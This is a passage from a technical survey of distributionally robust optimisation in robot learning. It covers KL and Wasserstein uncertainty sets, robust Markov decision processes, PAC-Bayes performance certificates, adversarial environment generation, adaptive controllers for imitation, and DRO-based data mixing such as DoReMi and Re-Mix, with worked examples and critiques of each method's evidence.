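One direction follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which implies that $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^f]$ for any bounded function $f$. Setting $f=\ell/\lambda$ and multiplying by $\lambda$ shows that every positive $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Under mild conditions, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst expected loss. The worst distribution then gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so examples with a higher loss get more weight.

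Suppose that a policy fails in 10% of its trials, and let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For $\rho=0.1$, the right side of the formula is

$$0.1\lambda+\lambda\log(0.9+0.1e^{1/\lambda}).$$

Its minimum is at $\lambda\approx0.88$, where it equals about 0.257. The policy therefore fails in at most about 25.7% of trials under any distribution in the ball. The worst-case distribution gives each failed trial about 3.1 times the weight of a successful one.

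This calculation is useful for judging a policy, but it would not help to choose one. With a loss of 0 or 1, the worst-case failure rate depends only on the ordinary failure rate and never falls when that rate rises, so training against a KL ball would rank policies just as ordinary training does.

The ranking can change when some errors are larger than others. Suppose policy A always misses the grasp point by 1 cm, while policy B is exact in 95% of trials and misses by 15 cm in the rest. B has the lower average error, 0.75 cm. But within an uncertainty set of radius 0.1, B's misses can make up 17% of trials, which raises its average error to 2.6 cm. A's average error stays at 1 cm, so DRO ranks A higher.

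### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with objects that are missing from the training data. Its radius limits the average cost of moving probability mass, and the designer chooses the cost $c(z,z_0)$ of changing an example $z_0$ into $z$. If changing a mug into a bowl has a finite cost, the ball includes distributions with some bowls.

The protection is therefore only as good as the cost function. A natural choice for images is the sum of squared differences between pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel of a 64 by 64 greyscale image by 0.1 then has a cost of about 41, while turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white has a cost of 25. By this measure, slightly brighter lighting changes the image more than a white patch covering the cup's handle.

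*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) often sets the transport cost of changing the label to infinity, so that only the image can change. For a robot policy, where the label is the action, this assumes that the right action stays the same when the image changes. If the altered image shows the cup 3 cm further left but the recorded grasp has not moved, the policy learns a grasp that misses the cup.

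The Wasserstein ball has a dual too:

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda(\pi;Z)],\qquad \phi_\lambda(\pi;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\pi;z)-\lambda c(z,z_0)\}.$$

The function $\phi_\lambda$ is the largest value, over altered versions of an example, of the loss minus a penalty for the alteration. Finding the alteration that gives this maximum can be very hard when the model is a neural network. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix $\lambda$ instead of prescribing a radius, and minimise the average of $\phi_\lambda$. Each training step draws an example, changes it by 15 steps of gradient ascent on $\ell-\lambda c$, and updates the network on the result. If the loss is smooth in the input and $\lambda$ is large enough, $\ell-\lambda c$ has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

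Suppose a policy misses the cup by $z_0$ centimetres, where $z_0^2$ averages 1 cm². Let the loss be $z^2$ and the cost of changing the miss to $z$ be $(z-z_0)^2$. For any $\lambda>1$, the worst alteration multiplies every miss by $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. At $\lambda=11$, the misses grow by 10%, the average cost is 0.01 cm² and the average loss rises to 1.21 cm². At $\lambda=2$, the misses double, the average cost is 1 cm² and the average loss is 4 cm². For $\lambda\le1$, the penalty is too weak to bound the loss. The radius therefore results from training, and one can measure it afterwards as the average cost of the alterations.

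The method comes with a certificate. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, and for every policy in the class, every radius and every $\lambda$ at once,

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\pi;Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution behind the training data. The first two terms on the right can be computed if the inner maximisation is solved. The third covers sampling error, and for a model with $d$ parameters it grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, that factor is 10, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Sinha and colleagues left this term out when they plotted the certificate against test results, and they warn that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses. They also give a version without this term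 for a fixed set of test examples, but it covers only changes to those examples.

The certificate is easiest to compute for small changes and smooth networks. With ReLU units, which are common but not smooth, finding the worst alteration is NP-hard. In a test on handwritten digits with smooth units, $\ell-\lambda c$ had a single peak for 98% of the training images. With a smaller $\lambda$, which allows larger changes, more than 10% of the images failed this condition, and the method became a heuristic. Against large changes, the method did worse than other forms of adversarial training.

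### When the guarantee covers a new kitchen

The basic guarantee of DRO is that if the test distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the expected loss there cannot exceed the largest expected loss over $\mathcal{U}$, which training minimises. The proof takes one line. The difficulty is in ensuring that the test distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

The statistical theory that Kuhn and colleagues survey secures a premise of this kind for test data from the training distribution. They centre the ball on the $N$ recorded examples, and they want the worst-case loss $\hat L_N$ of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ to be an upper bound on its true loss:

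$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\pi;Z)]\le\hat L_N\big)\ge1-\eta.$$

The ball needed to cover sampling error can be smaller when there are more data. For one uncertainty set, based on the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, the radius that gives the least conservative bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for large $N$. Ten times as many demonstrations from one kitchen therefore reduce the radius to a tenth, but they do not make the next kitchen any more similar to the first, so a radius chosen to cover sampling error may not cover the change to a new home.

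Another problem with a KL ball around recorded images is that it contains no realistic distribution of new images, even from the same kitchen, because camera images almost never repeat exactly. Statistical guarantees for such balls need a different argument from the one-line proof. A KL ball over a few named categories, such as mugs and glasses, avoids this problem.

### Choosing the radius

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for lifting a cup, loses 3 for breaking it and gets 0 for leaving it alone. It breaks 10% of cups in training, so an attempt is worth $0.9-0.3=0.6$ points on average. Attempts lose points on average if the robot breaks more than 25% of cups, and the KL ball includes such breakage rates once its radius exceeds about 0.092. With a radius of 0.1, worst-case training therefore teaches the robot to leave every cup alone.

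If the robot would break 15% of the cups in a new kitchen, leaving them alone gives up 0.4 points per cup. If it would break 40%, leaving them alone is right, but a robot trained with a radius of 0.05 would still try and lose 0.6 points per attempt. The designer cannot tell from the first kitchen's data which case to expect.

The same trade-off appears in a geometric form in a method by Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*. They surround each state in the expert's recordings with a Wasserstein ball and train the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution in that ball. Since nobody recorded what the expert would do in those nearby states, they extrapolate from the expert's action and its derivatives, which they assume are known. A second term in the loss penalises actions that bring the robot too close to a wall. For a wall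 at a given position, the required margin is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk and $m$ the number of walls. With two walls and a risk of 5%, the margin is 6.3 times the radius, so a radius of 5 cm keeps the robot's predicted position 32 cm from each wall. In a narrow kitchen, it might have nowhere left to go.

A bound from control theory gives the radius in principle, but that bound depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the radius used to train it. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan therefore chose the radius empirically.

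The method was tested on a simulated drone that had to copy an expert's circular flight without crossing two walls. The robust version turned away near the walls, while the three versions with standard training crossed them, even the one without disturbances. This comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the uncertainty ball alone, because only the robust version had the safety term. Without that term, a policy is trained to copy a circle that reaches the walls, and nothing in the training penalises crossing them.

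Another option is to make training harder in stages. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines robust training with a curriculum whose pace depends on the learner's progress. Starting gradually might keep a policy from learning to do nothing, but someone still has to choose how much robustness is enough.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Two works of 2005 extended worst-case optimisation to sequences of decisions: Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In a robust Markov decision process, each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. The best worst-case value $V$ satisfies the robust Bellman equation

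$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big],$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor. Starting from any guess for $V$, each application of the right side to every state shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repetition converges to the solution. The inner problem is an ordinary DRO problem with $-V$ as the loss. If $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is a KL ball, the dual given earlier solves it with a search over one number.

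The equation relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary can choose from each set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ independently of its choices elsewhere. The worst overall model then combines the worst choice for each state-action pair, so the computation can handle each pair separately. Without such structure, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard in general.

Rectangularity is convenient but describes friction poorly, because it lets friction change between steps of a task. Suppose a robot must grip a cup and then release it. A slippery cup falls during the grip 20% of the time but always comes free. A sticky cup never falls but stays stuck to the gripper 20% of the time. The robot therefore succeeds in 80% of trials with either cup. A rectangular adversary can make the same cup slippery during the grip and sticky during the release, which lowers the success rate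 to $0.8\times0.8=64\%$. If pushing the cup to its destination always works 70% of the time, the robust policy will push, although gripping works better for both cups.

The independent choices also remove the benefit of learning about the cup. A real robot that feels a cup slip a little can tighten its grip for the rest of the task. In a rectangular model, a slip gives no information about the friction at the next state, so the computed policy gains nothing by testing the cup or remembering what happened. The alternative is to draw the friction once and keep it fixed until the episode ends, as in Kirk and colleagues' definition of a context. This is more realistic, but the equation above no longer applies.

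This kind of pessimism does not always hurt performance. Sinha and colleagues tested a robust form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated cart that balances a pole. After each step, training replaced the simulator's next state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, which in this task meant a pole tilted further from the vertical. They then changed the simulator's physics and counted the steps before the pole fell or the cart left its track. The table gives the average over 1,000 trials, each limited to 400 steps.

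| Physics | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust policy was much better under all three harder conditions. It also matched the ordinary one under the original physics, although the 400-step limit could hide a difference. In this task, recovering from a larger tilt is useful whatever its cause, so training with disturbances that changed at every step prepared the policy for a constant change in mass or gravity. A harder test would be a task in which heavy and light objects need opposite responses.

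### How much data a robust policy needs

The robust Bellman equation assumes the centre of each uncertainty set is known, but a robot has to estimate it. Sinha and colleagues divided the pole's angle and speed into 450 states, with two actions in each. Estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 can take about 10,000 samples, so covering all 900 state-action pairs could take 9 million. A table for an arm with seven joints and 30 positions per joint would have about 22 billion states, not counting the positions of any objects around it. This is one reason for work such as *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), which does not assume a finite list of states.

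Rare events make estimation harder. If a cup slips in 1% of grasps, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded grasps contain no slip. When they contain none, every distribution in a KL ball around the recordings gives slips zero probability, whatever the radius, so robust training accounts for slips no better than ordinary training does.

Recent theory has extended finite-sample guarantees to settings closer to a working robot's. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) covers constrained problems, in which a policy must also respect limits, such as a maximum grip force. *ORVIT* (2025) presents a near-optimal method for online learning, where the robot gathers data by acting and cannot sample states at will. This restriction matters because the robot may rarely visit, under normal conditions, the states that matter most in the worst case.

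Two 2026 papers replace discounted reward with the long-run average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so discounting is poorly suited to judging a robot that works all day. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses minimax-optimal learning, meaning that no method could need substantially fewer samples on the hardest problems. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees under weak communication. Roughly, this condition requires that some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the robot eventually leaves for good. A task in which the robot can break a cup violates the condition unless someone replaces the cup.

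## Robot policies with certified performance under shift

A performance certificate is a proven upper limit on a policy's cost in untested conditions. It holds with a stated probability and only for stated kinds of change. One way to obtain a certificate is to treat the training environments as a statistical sample and use their number to calculate the limit. Another is to add a controller that keeps the robot close to the behaviour the designer analysed.

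### PAC-Bayes control

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) treat each environment as a single training example. They assume that the $N$ training environments, such as rooms full of obstacles or objects to grasp, are independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A simulator runs the policy in each environment and returns a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the performance guarantee holds only with high probability.

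The policy itself is random: the robot draws its parameters from a distribution $P$. Before looking at any training environment, the designer fixes another distribution over parameters, the prior $P_0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training environments, every choice of $P$ satisfies

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)\;\le\;C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

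Here $C_S$ is the average cost in the training environments and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the expected cost in a new one. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from the prior, so the added term is larger for a policy that fits the training environments closely. Training minimises the whole right side. A neural network with fixed weights has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the method needs a random policy.

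With $N=1{,}000$, a KL divergence of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, the added term is about 0.097. If the policy collides in 8% of the training environments, the theorem bounds the collision rate in new environments at 17.7%, and a tighter form gives 14.3%. With 10,000 environments and the same divergence, the added term falls to 0.032.

The table compares the guarantees, each of which holds with 99% probability, with the measured success rates.

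| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ground robot, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated ground robot, 10 adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Simulated grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Real drone, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

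The ground robot needed few environments because it had few policies to choose from. With a uniform prior over 50 candidates, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 50\approx3.9$. The grasping network has far more parameters, but Majumdar and colleagues kept its pretrained image layers fixed and trained only the last three layers. They also centred the prior on a grasp near the middle of the object, which is a sensible guess. The same network trained without the added term lifted 78.0% of the 1,000 test objects, four percentage points less than with it. The difference is about twice its standard error and comes from one trained network of each kind.

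The guarantee applies to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, and it bounds only the average loss across them. If 5% of the objects are wine glasses, a policy that breaks every wine glass can still have a low certified bound on its average loss.

### The drone flights

In the hardware test, a 75-gram drone flew at 2 metres per second through a netted area with large cylinders. A flight counted as a success if the drone avoided every obstacle for five seconds and landed safely. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray distance sensor on the drone would have measured. The policy steered using only those simulated distances.

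Eighteen successes in 20 flights are consistent with the guarantee of 88.6% but test it only loosely, since a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The theorem applies to new simulated environments, and it covers real flights only if the simulator reproduces the drone's motion and the way the experimenters arranged the cylinders. Majumdar and colleagues fitted the simulator to recorded flights to make it more plausible that the simulated motion matched the real drone's. The simulated sensor avoided the errors that a real camera would have made.

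### A guarantee for bounded shifts

Majumdar and colleagues extend the theorem to test environments from a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, provided that its KL divergence from $\mathcal{D}$ is at most $B$. The formula of Donsker and Varadhan then gives

$$C_{\mathcal{D}'}(P)\le B+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{C}\big],$$

and the original theorem limits the expectation on the right, using the training environments.

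They tested this on the ground robot by changing how often obstacles of each size appeared. Radii ranged from 10 cm to 110 cm, with small ones more common in training and all sizes equally common in the test, which gives $B=0.0819$. After training in 5,000 environments, the robot had a guaranteed success rate of 80.3% and a measured one of 91.8%. Even unlimited training environments would raise the guarantee only to about 83%, because the measured failure rate in the training distribution was about 5.4% and the worst distribution within the permitted divergence could raise that to about 17%.

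The extension certifies the policy for more distributions but does not make it more robust. The cost here is always 0 or 1, so $e^C=1+(e-1)C$. Substituting this into the robust bound shows that the same $P$ minimises both the robust bound and the ordinary one, consistent with the previous section's result for KL balls.

The experimenters could calculate $B$ because they had chosen both distributions. Someone who installs a robot in a new home has no formula for the distribution there, so they cannot calculate $B$. The guarantee also no longer holds if the home contains a kind of object that never occurs in training.

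### Training on adversarially generated environments

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, measure distance in the latent space of an autoencoder trained on the environments, because distances between pixels are a poor basis for a Wasserstein ball. A small step in that space might give a mug a narrower opening.

Their method, DRAGEN, repeats the following steps 30 times:

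1. Run the current policy in every training environment in a simulator and record the cost.
2. Train the autoencoder together with a small network that predicts the cost from the compressed description $z$. A penalty limits how steeply the predicted cost can change with $z$, which encourages environments of similar difficulty to lie close together.
3. Pick some environments and change their descriptions by gradient ascent on $\tilde C(z)-\lambda\|z-z_0\|$, where $\tilde C$ is the predicted cost and $z_0$ the original description.
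4. Decode the results into new images or 3D objects, add them to the training set, and train the policy further.

The third step is the relaxation that Sinha and colleagues used for classifiers. In DRAGEN, the robot practises on the new mug in simulation and can learn a different grasp, so the method does not need to assume that the right action stays the same.

The certificate is weaker than the method's name implies because it limits only the predicted cost. If the predicted cost changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance, then its average over any distribution in a ball of radius $\rho$ exceeds the average at the centre by at most $\gamma\rho$. If the average at the centre is 0.10, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.2$, the limit is 0.20. The theorem does not limit the difference between predicted and true cost for a generated object. In practice, Ren and Majumdar stop the gradient ascent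 once the predicted cost has risen by a fifth of its observed range, so they never set a radius.

The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Ren and Majumdar trained grasping policies on 255 simulated objects and tested them on 40 common objects, using a real Franka Panda arm with a depth camera. For each method, they tested three policies from separate training runs.

| Objects added during training | Objects lifted, out of 40 |
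|---|---|
| None | 34, 34, 33 |
| Random combinations of simple shapes (domain randomisation) | 36, 36, 36 |
| EGAD, a published set of artificial shapes | 37, 36, 36 |
| Adversarial objects (DRAGEN) | 39, 39, 38 |

The three runs agree closely, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the differences between the policies. But all the policies were tested on the same 40 objects, and DRAGEN succeeded on only two or three more than domain randomisation did. A different set of household objects could change the ranking.

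A simulated experiment gives better evidence that the search for difficult environments matters. A camera mounted on a pendulum faced a picture of a handwritten digit, and the policy had to swing the pendulum upright using only that view. Ren and Majumdar trained on one collection of digits and tested on another. For the digit 6, policies trained with DRAGEN earned a normalised reward of 0.84, compared with 0.79 without the limit on steepness, 0.76 with random changes to the compressed descriptions, and 0.73 without added images. The pattern was similar for most digits, although for 3 and 4 DRAGEN did about as well as the best alternative.

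### Layered controllers for imitation

The methods so far need a simulator or repeated trials. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, seek a certificate for a policy that learns only from demonstrations. They describe the real robot by

$$dX_t=\big[f(t,X_t)+g(t)\,u_t+\Lambda_\mu(t,X_t)\big]dt+\Lambda_\sigma(t,X_t)\,dW_t.$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ form the known model, $u_t$ is the command, $\Lambda_\mu$ is an unknown force, and the last term is a random disturbance of unknown strength. The quantity to certify is the largest expected distance, at any time, between the real robot's state and the state the expert would reach under the known model.

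This distance is at most the sum of two other distances. The first is between the expert and the learned policy when both run on the known model. The second is between the learned policy on the known model and the complete system on the real robot. The architecture has a separate layer for each.

The upper layer is Taylor series imitation learning. It matches the expert's actions and their derivatives, which indicate how the expert would respond to a slightly different state. The theory assumes the expert's control is contracting, meaning it pulls nearby trajectories together at a rate of at least $\lambda$, so errors do not compound. If the policy's command is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ and $g$ amplifies commands by at most $\Delta_g$, the robot stays within $\Delta_g\varepsilon/\lambda$ of the expert's path. With $\lambda=0.5$ per second and $\Delta_g=1$, a velocity error of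 2 cm per second causes a deviation of at most 4 cm, however long the task lasts.

The lower layer is an adaptive controller, which needs no training. It uses the known model to predict the robot's state, compares the prediction with the measured state at short intervals, and attributes the difference to an unknown force. It smooths its estimate of this force with a low-pass filter and subtracts the result from the policy's command. For example, if a worn gearbox resists the motor, the arm lags behind the prediction and the controller increases the motor's torque.

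The resulting bound on the expected distance is

$$\rho=\rho_{\text{policy}}+\rho_{\text{disturbance}}.$$

The first term holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. It shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$ and grows as $1/\delta$. Going from 20 to 200 demonstrations would make it nearly six times smaller. The second term does not depend on $n$. It covers changes in the starting state and all unknown forces and disturbances that grow with the state no faster than a limit known in advance. It also defines an uncertainty set, which is a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of states that the learned policy would produce under the known model. The real distribution stays within this ball. The designer no longer guesses the ball's radius directly, but still has to supply the limits on the forces.

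The proof has gaps, some of which Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge. The controller's theorem requires the learned policy's trajectories to stay bounded under the known model, but the imitation method does not ensure this for new starting states. They therefore state the final bound relative to the recorded demonstrations rather than everything the expert might do. The controller also requires the learned policy to be contracting, but they assume this only of the expert. They argue that the controller can absorb the difference but do not work out the details. They also assume that the known model reproduces the demonstrations exactly, though they note that one could add its error to the bound.

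The tests were only in simulation, on a system with four variables and four inputs. After training on 20 demonstrations, the policy imitated the expert well under the known model but became unstable once the simulation included unknown forces and noise. With the adaptive controller, the deviation stayed bounded across 100 runs. This is a favourable case, because four inputs can push against a disturbance in every direction. A robot arm's joint motors can counteract friction in the joints, but they cannot directly stop a cup from sliding out of the gripper.

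### Feeding the certificate back into training

Gahlawat and colleagues train the policy as usual and add the controller afterwards, whereas Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also use the controller's certificate during training. The radius of their uncertainty ball around each demonstrated state, described in the previous section, combines the controller's bound on the effect of unknown forces with a term for the random noise that the known model already includes.

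In the second part, the proof bounds the squared distance but mistakenly adds that bound to the radius as if it were a distance. If the mean squared deviation is 0.01 m², the radius should grow by 0.1 m, not 0.01 m. Taking the square root fixes the argument. The error does not affect the experiment, because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the radius by trial.

If the radius is valid, the safety condition keeps the probability that the robot's next state crosses a wall at or below the accepted risk. This bound covers one step from a demonstrated state, not a whole flight. Training penalises violations of the condition but does not rule them out, so the bound holds only where the trained policy has brought the penalty to zero.

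In the drone simulations, the unknown disturbance oscillated at 3 to 4 radians per second, while the adaptive controller's filter had a bandwidth of 5. Even with a perfect estimate of the disturbance, the filtered correction would arrive late and too weak, leaving about 51% to 62% of the disturbance's amplitude. But the controller would cancel a steady wind almost completely after a short time. In the simulations, the controller kept the drone closer to the intended circle, although the results are shown only as plotted paths, without success rates.

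### An unfamiliar object in front of the camera

Suppose that a robot has learned to grasp mugs, bowls and a few glasses, and is then used in a kitchen that contains only glasses. The PAC-Bayes guarantee covers new objects drawn from the training distribution, but the objects in this kitchen follow a different distribution. If glasses made up 5% of the training objects, the KL divergence of the kitchen distribution from the training distribution is $\log 20\approx3.0$. A failure bound of 29.4%, as in the grasping experiment, rises to 100% at a divergence of about 1.2, so the certificate is still true in this kitchen but doesn't rule out failure on every grasp.

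DRAGEN can add such an object to training only if its autoencoder can generate it. In the grasping experiment the autoencoder represented only shape, so it could generate a taller or narrower glass, but not the transparency that may cause a depth camera to measure the table behind it. Even a simple visual change can greatly reduce a camera-based policy's performance. In one version of the pendulum experiment, the backdrop contained a coloured ellipse that was closer to the centre at test time than in training. DRAGEN's normalised reward fell from 0.86 to 0.43, while the reward from training without added images fell further, from 0.89 to 0.36.

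The layered controllers assume that the robot measures its own state, and neither experiment used a camera. If a camera-based estimate puts the glass 3 cm too far to the left, the arm's joints still move as the model predicts, so the adaptive controller has no error to correct and the gripper goes to the wrong place. The glass may also need a gentler grip than any in the demonstrations, and copying the expert exactly would then break it. Gahlawat and colleagues propose adding camera-based perception in future work. Their certificate would then need a bound on the camera's error for unfamiliar objects, and identifiability theorems do not bound that error in a new environment.

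## Choosing robot training data by worst-case loss

The largest robot policies have no performance certificates. Their designers pool demonstrations from many laboratories and must decide how much of each dataset to use. More data can make a policy worse. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), adding recordings from other robots to a public collection lowered success on real robots to 73.8%, and adding simulated recordings lowered it to 72.1%. Every pretrained policy still did much better than one trained from scratch. Several methods now use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to choose the proportion of each dataset.

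### Group DRO

In group DRO, the uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of $m$ listed groups of data. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_q\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If a policy has a loss of 0.2 on mugs and 0.5 on glasses, the worst mixture contains only glasses.

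Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, solve this problem by alternating between two updates. If each step uses data from every group, the updates are

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta L_j(\theta)}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

The first update shifts weight towards groups with a high loss, and the second trains the model on the weighted loss. The weights can shift quickly. With $\eta=0.01$ and two groups whose losses stay at 0.9 and 0.6, the first group has 95% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Normally the model would improve on the first group, and that group's weight would stop growing.

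For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged model over $T$ steps approaches the lowest possible value, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks because their losses are not convex.

Group DRO can also fail to help large networks, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reduce on any group. In one experiment, networks classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and few of the men were blond. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ordinary training reached 37.8%. Group DRO's average accuracy was then about two points lower than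 that of ordinary training.

### Noisy demonstrations and excess loss

A group of robot demonstrations can have a high loss simply because the demonstrators were inconsistent. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two datasets. Dataset A is so noisy that no policy can achieve a loss below 0.90 on it, and the current policy is already at that level. On dataset B, the current policy has a loss of 0.60, and a better one could reach 0.20. Group DRO puts all its weight on A because A has the higher loss, even though only the loss on B can be reduced.

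The remedy is to compare the policy with a reference model that has already had ordinary training. The excess loss on group $g$ is

$$\Delta_g=L_g(\theta)-L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the example, the reference has a loss of 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B. The excess loss is therefore 0 on A and 0.10 on B, so the worst-case weight moves to B.

However, excess loss compares the policy with the reference, not with the best possible policy. Once the policy's loss on B falls to 0.50, both excess losses are zero and give no basis for preferring B, although the loss there could still fall to 0.20. The method could not distinguish a difficult task that the reference never learned from noise. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reference that is competent on every group.

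### DoReMi

Group DRO produces a model and a set of weights. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, keep only the weights, which they use to choose training data for a much larger language model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of the data.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss. Average the group weights over all training steps.
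3. Sample data according to these averages and train the large model in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the algorithm sets any negative excess loss on a word or word fragment to zero. It also mixes a small amount of equal weighting into every update, so no group's weight reaches zero.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on The Pile, a text collection with 22 sources. They used two 280-million-parameter models, a reference and a proxy, to choose how heavily to weight each source when training an 8-billion-parameter model. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation used to train the large model. Using only the proxy's loss, or only the reference's,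 did not give the same gains.

Here, worst-case training raised the share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers on arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%, although it might be expected to favour small or unusual sources. The large model's loss still fell on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because very easy and very unpredictable text both need few examples, while training on the text in between also helps with other sources.

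The weights depend on the proxy as well as the data. A billion-parameter proxy gave more weight to a different collection of web text, and its weights improved the large model less than the smaller proxy's weights did.

Later tests of such methods have had mixed results. *Aioli* (2024) found that no existing method for mixing language-model data consistently beat simple stratified sampling. In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi beat a fixed mixture on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, but its scores of about 26% were barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The prediction losses are more informative. In the smaller of two main experiments, DoReMi had the lowest overall loss, with its best results on the two largest sources, while a competing method did better on several small ones.

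### Re-Mix

Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, adapted DoReMi to robot demonstrations. Their method has four stages:

1. Normalise the actions in each dataset and divide them into discrete bins.
2. Train a reference policy and stop before it overfits.
3. Run group DRO on the excess loss to find the weights.
4. Train the final policy on data sampled with those weights.

The first stage makes losses from different robots easier to compare. Under a squared loss, a 1 cm error counts 100 times as much in a dataset recorded in millimetres as in one recorded in centimetres. Without early stopping, the reference policy can memorise a small dataset and have almost no loss on it. A new policy's loss then looks too high by comparison, and group DRO gives the small dataset too much weight.

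Hejna and colleagues used both the 11 datasets behind the RT-X models, a family of general robot policies, and the Bridge dataset, which they divided into 32 scenes. On the RT-X data, policies trained with the learned weights outperformed those with uniform weights by 38% on average and those with hand-chosen weights by 32%. On the full Bridge dataset, the learned weights did not improve performance, possibly because scenes from a single collection effort differ less than datasets from separate laboratories.

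The exact size of the gains is uncertain. The abstract of the conference version, *ReMix* (2024), reports gains of over 40% against uniform weights and over 20% against hand-chosen ones, but does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If uniform weights gave 40% success, a gain of 38 points would mean 78%, while a relative gain of 38% would mean about 55%. Hejna and colleagues also included in-domain demonstrations in training, so the results do not show how well the weights would work in a setup with no demonstrations of its own.

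### ProMix

Re-Mix trains its reference and proxy models at close to the size of the final policy. To find the weights with less compute, Sima and colleagues used a reference and a proxy with about 15 million trainable parameters each. They divided 9,500 episodes from Open X-Embodiment into seven groups, each with one task on one type of robot. The groups ranged from 368 episodes of cup stacking to 4,786 of table wiping.

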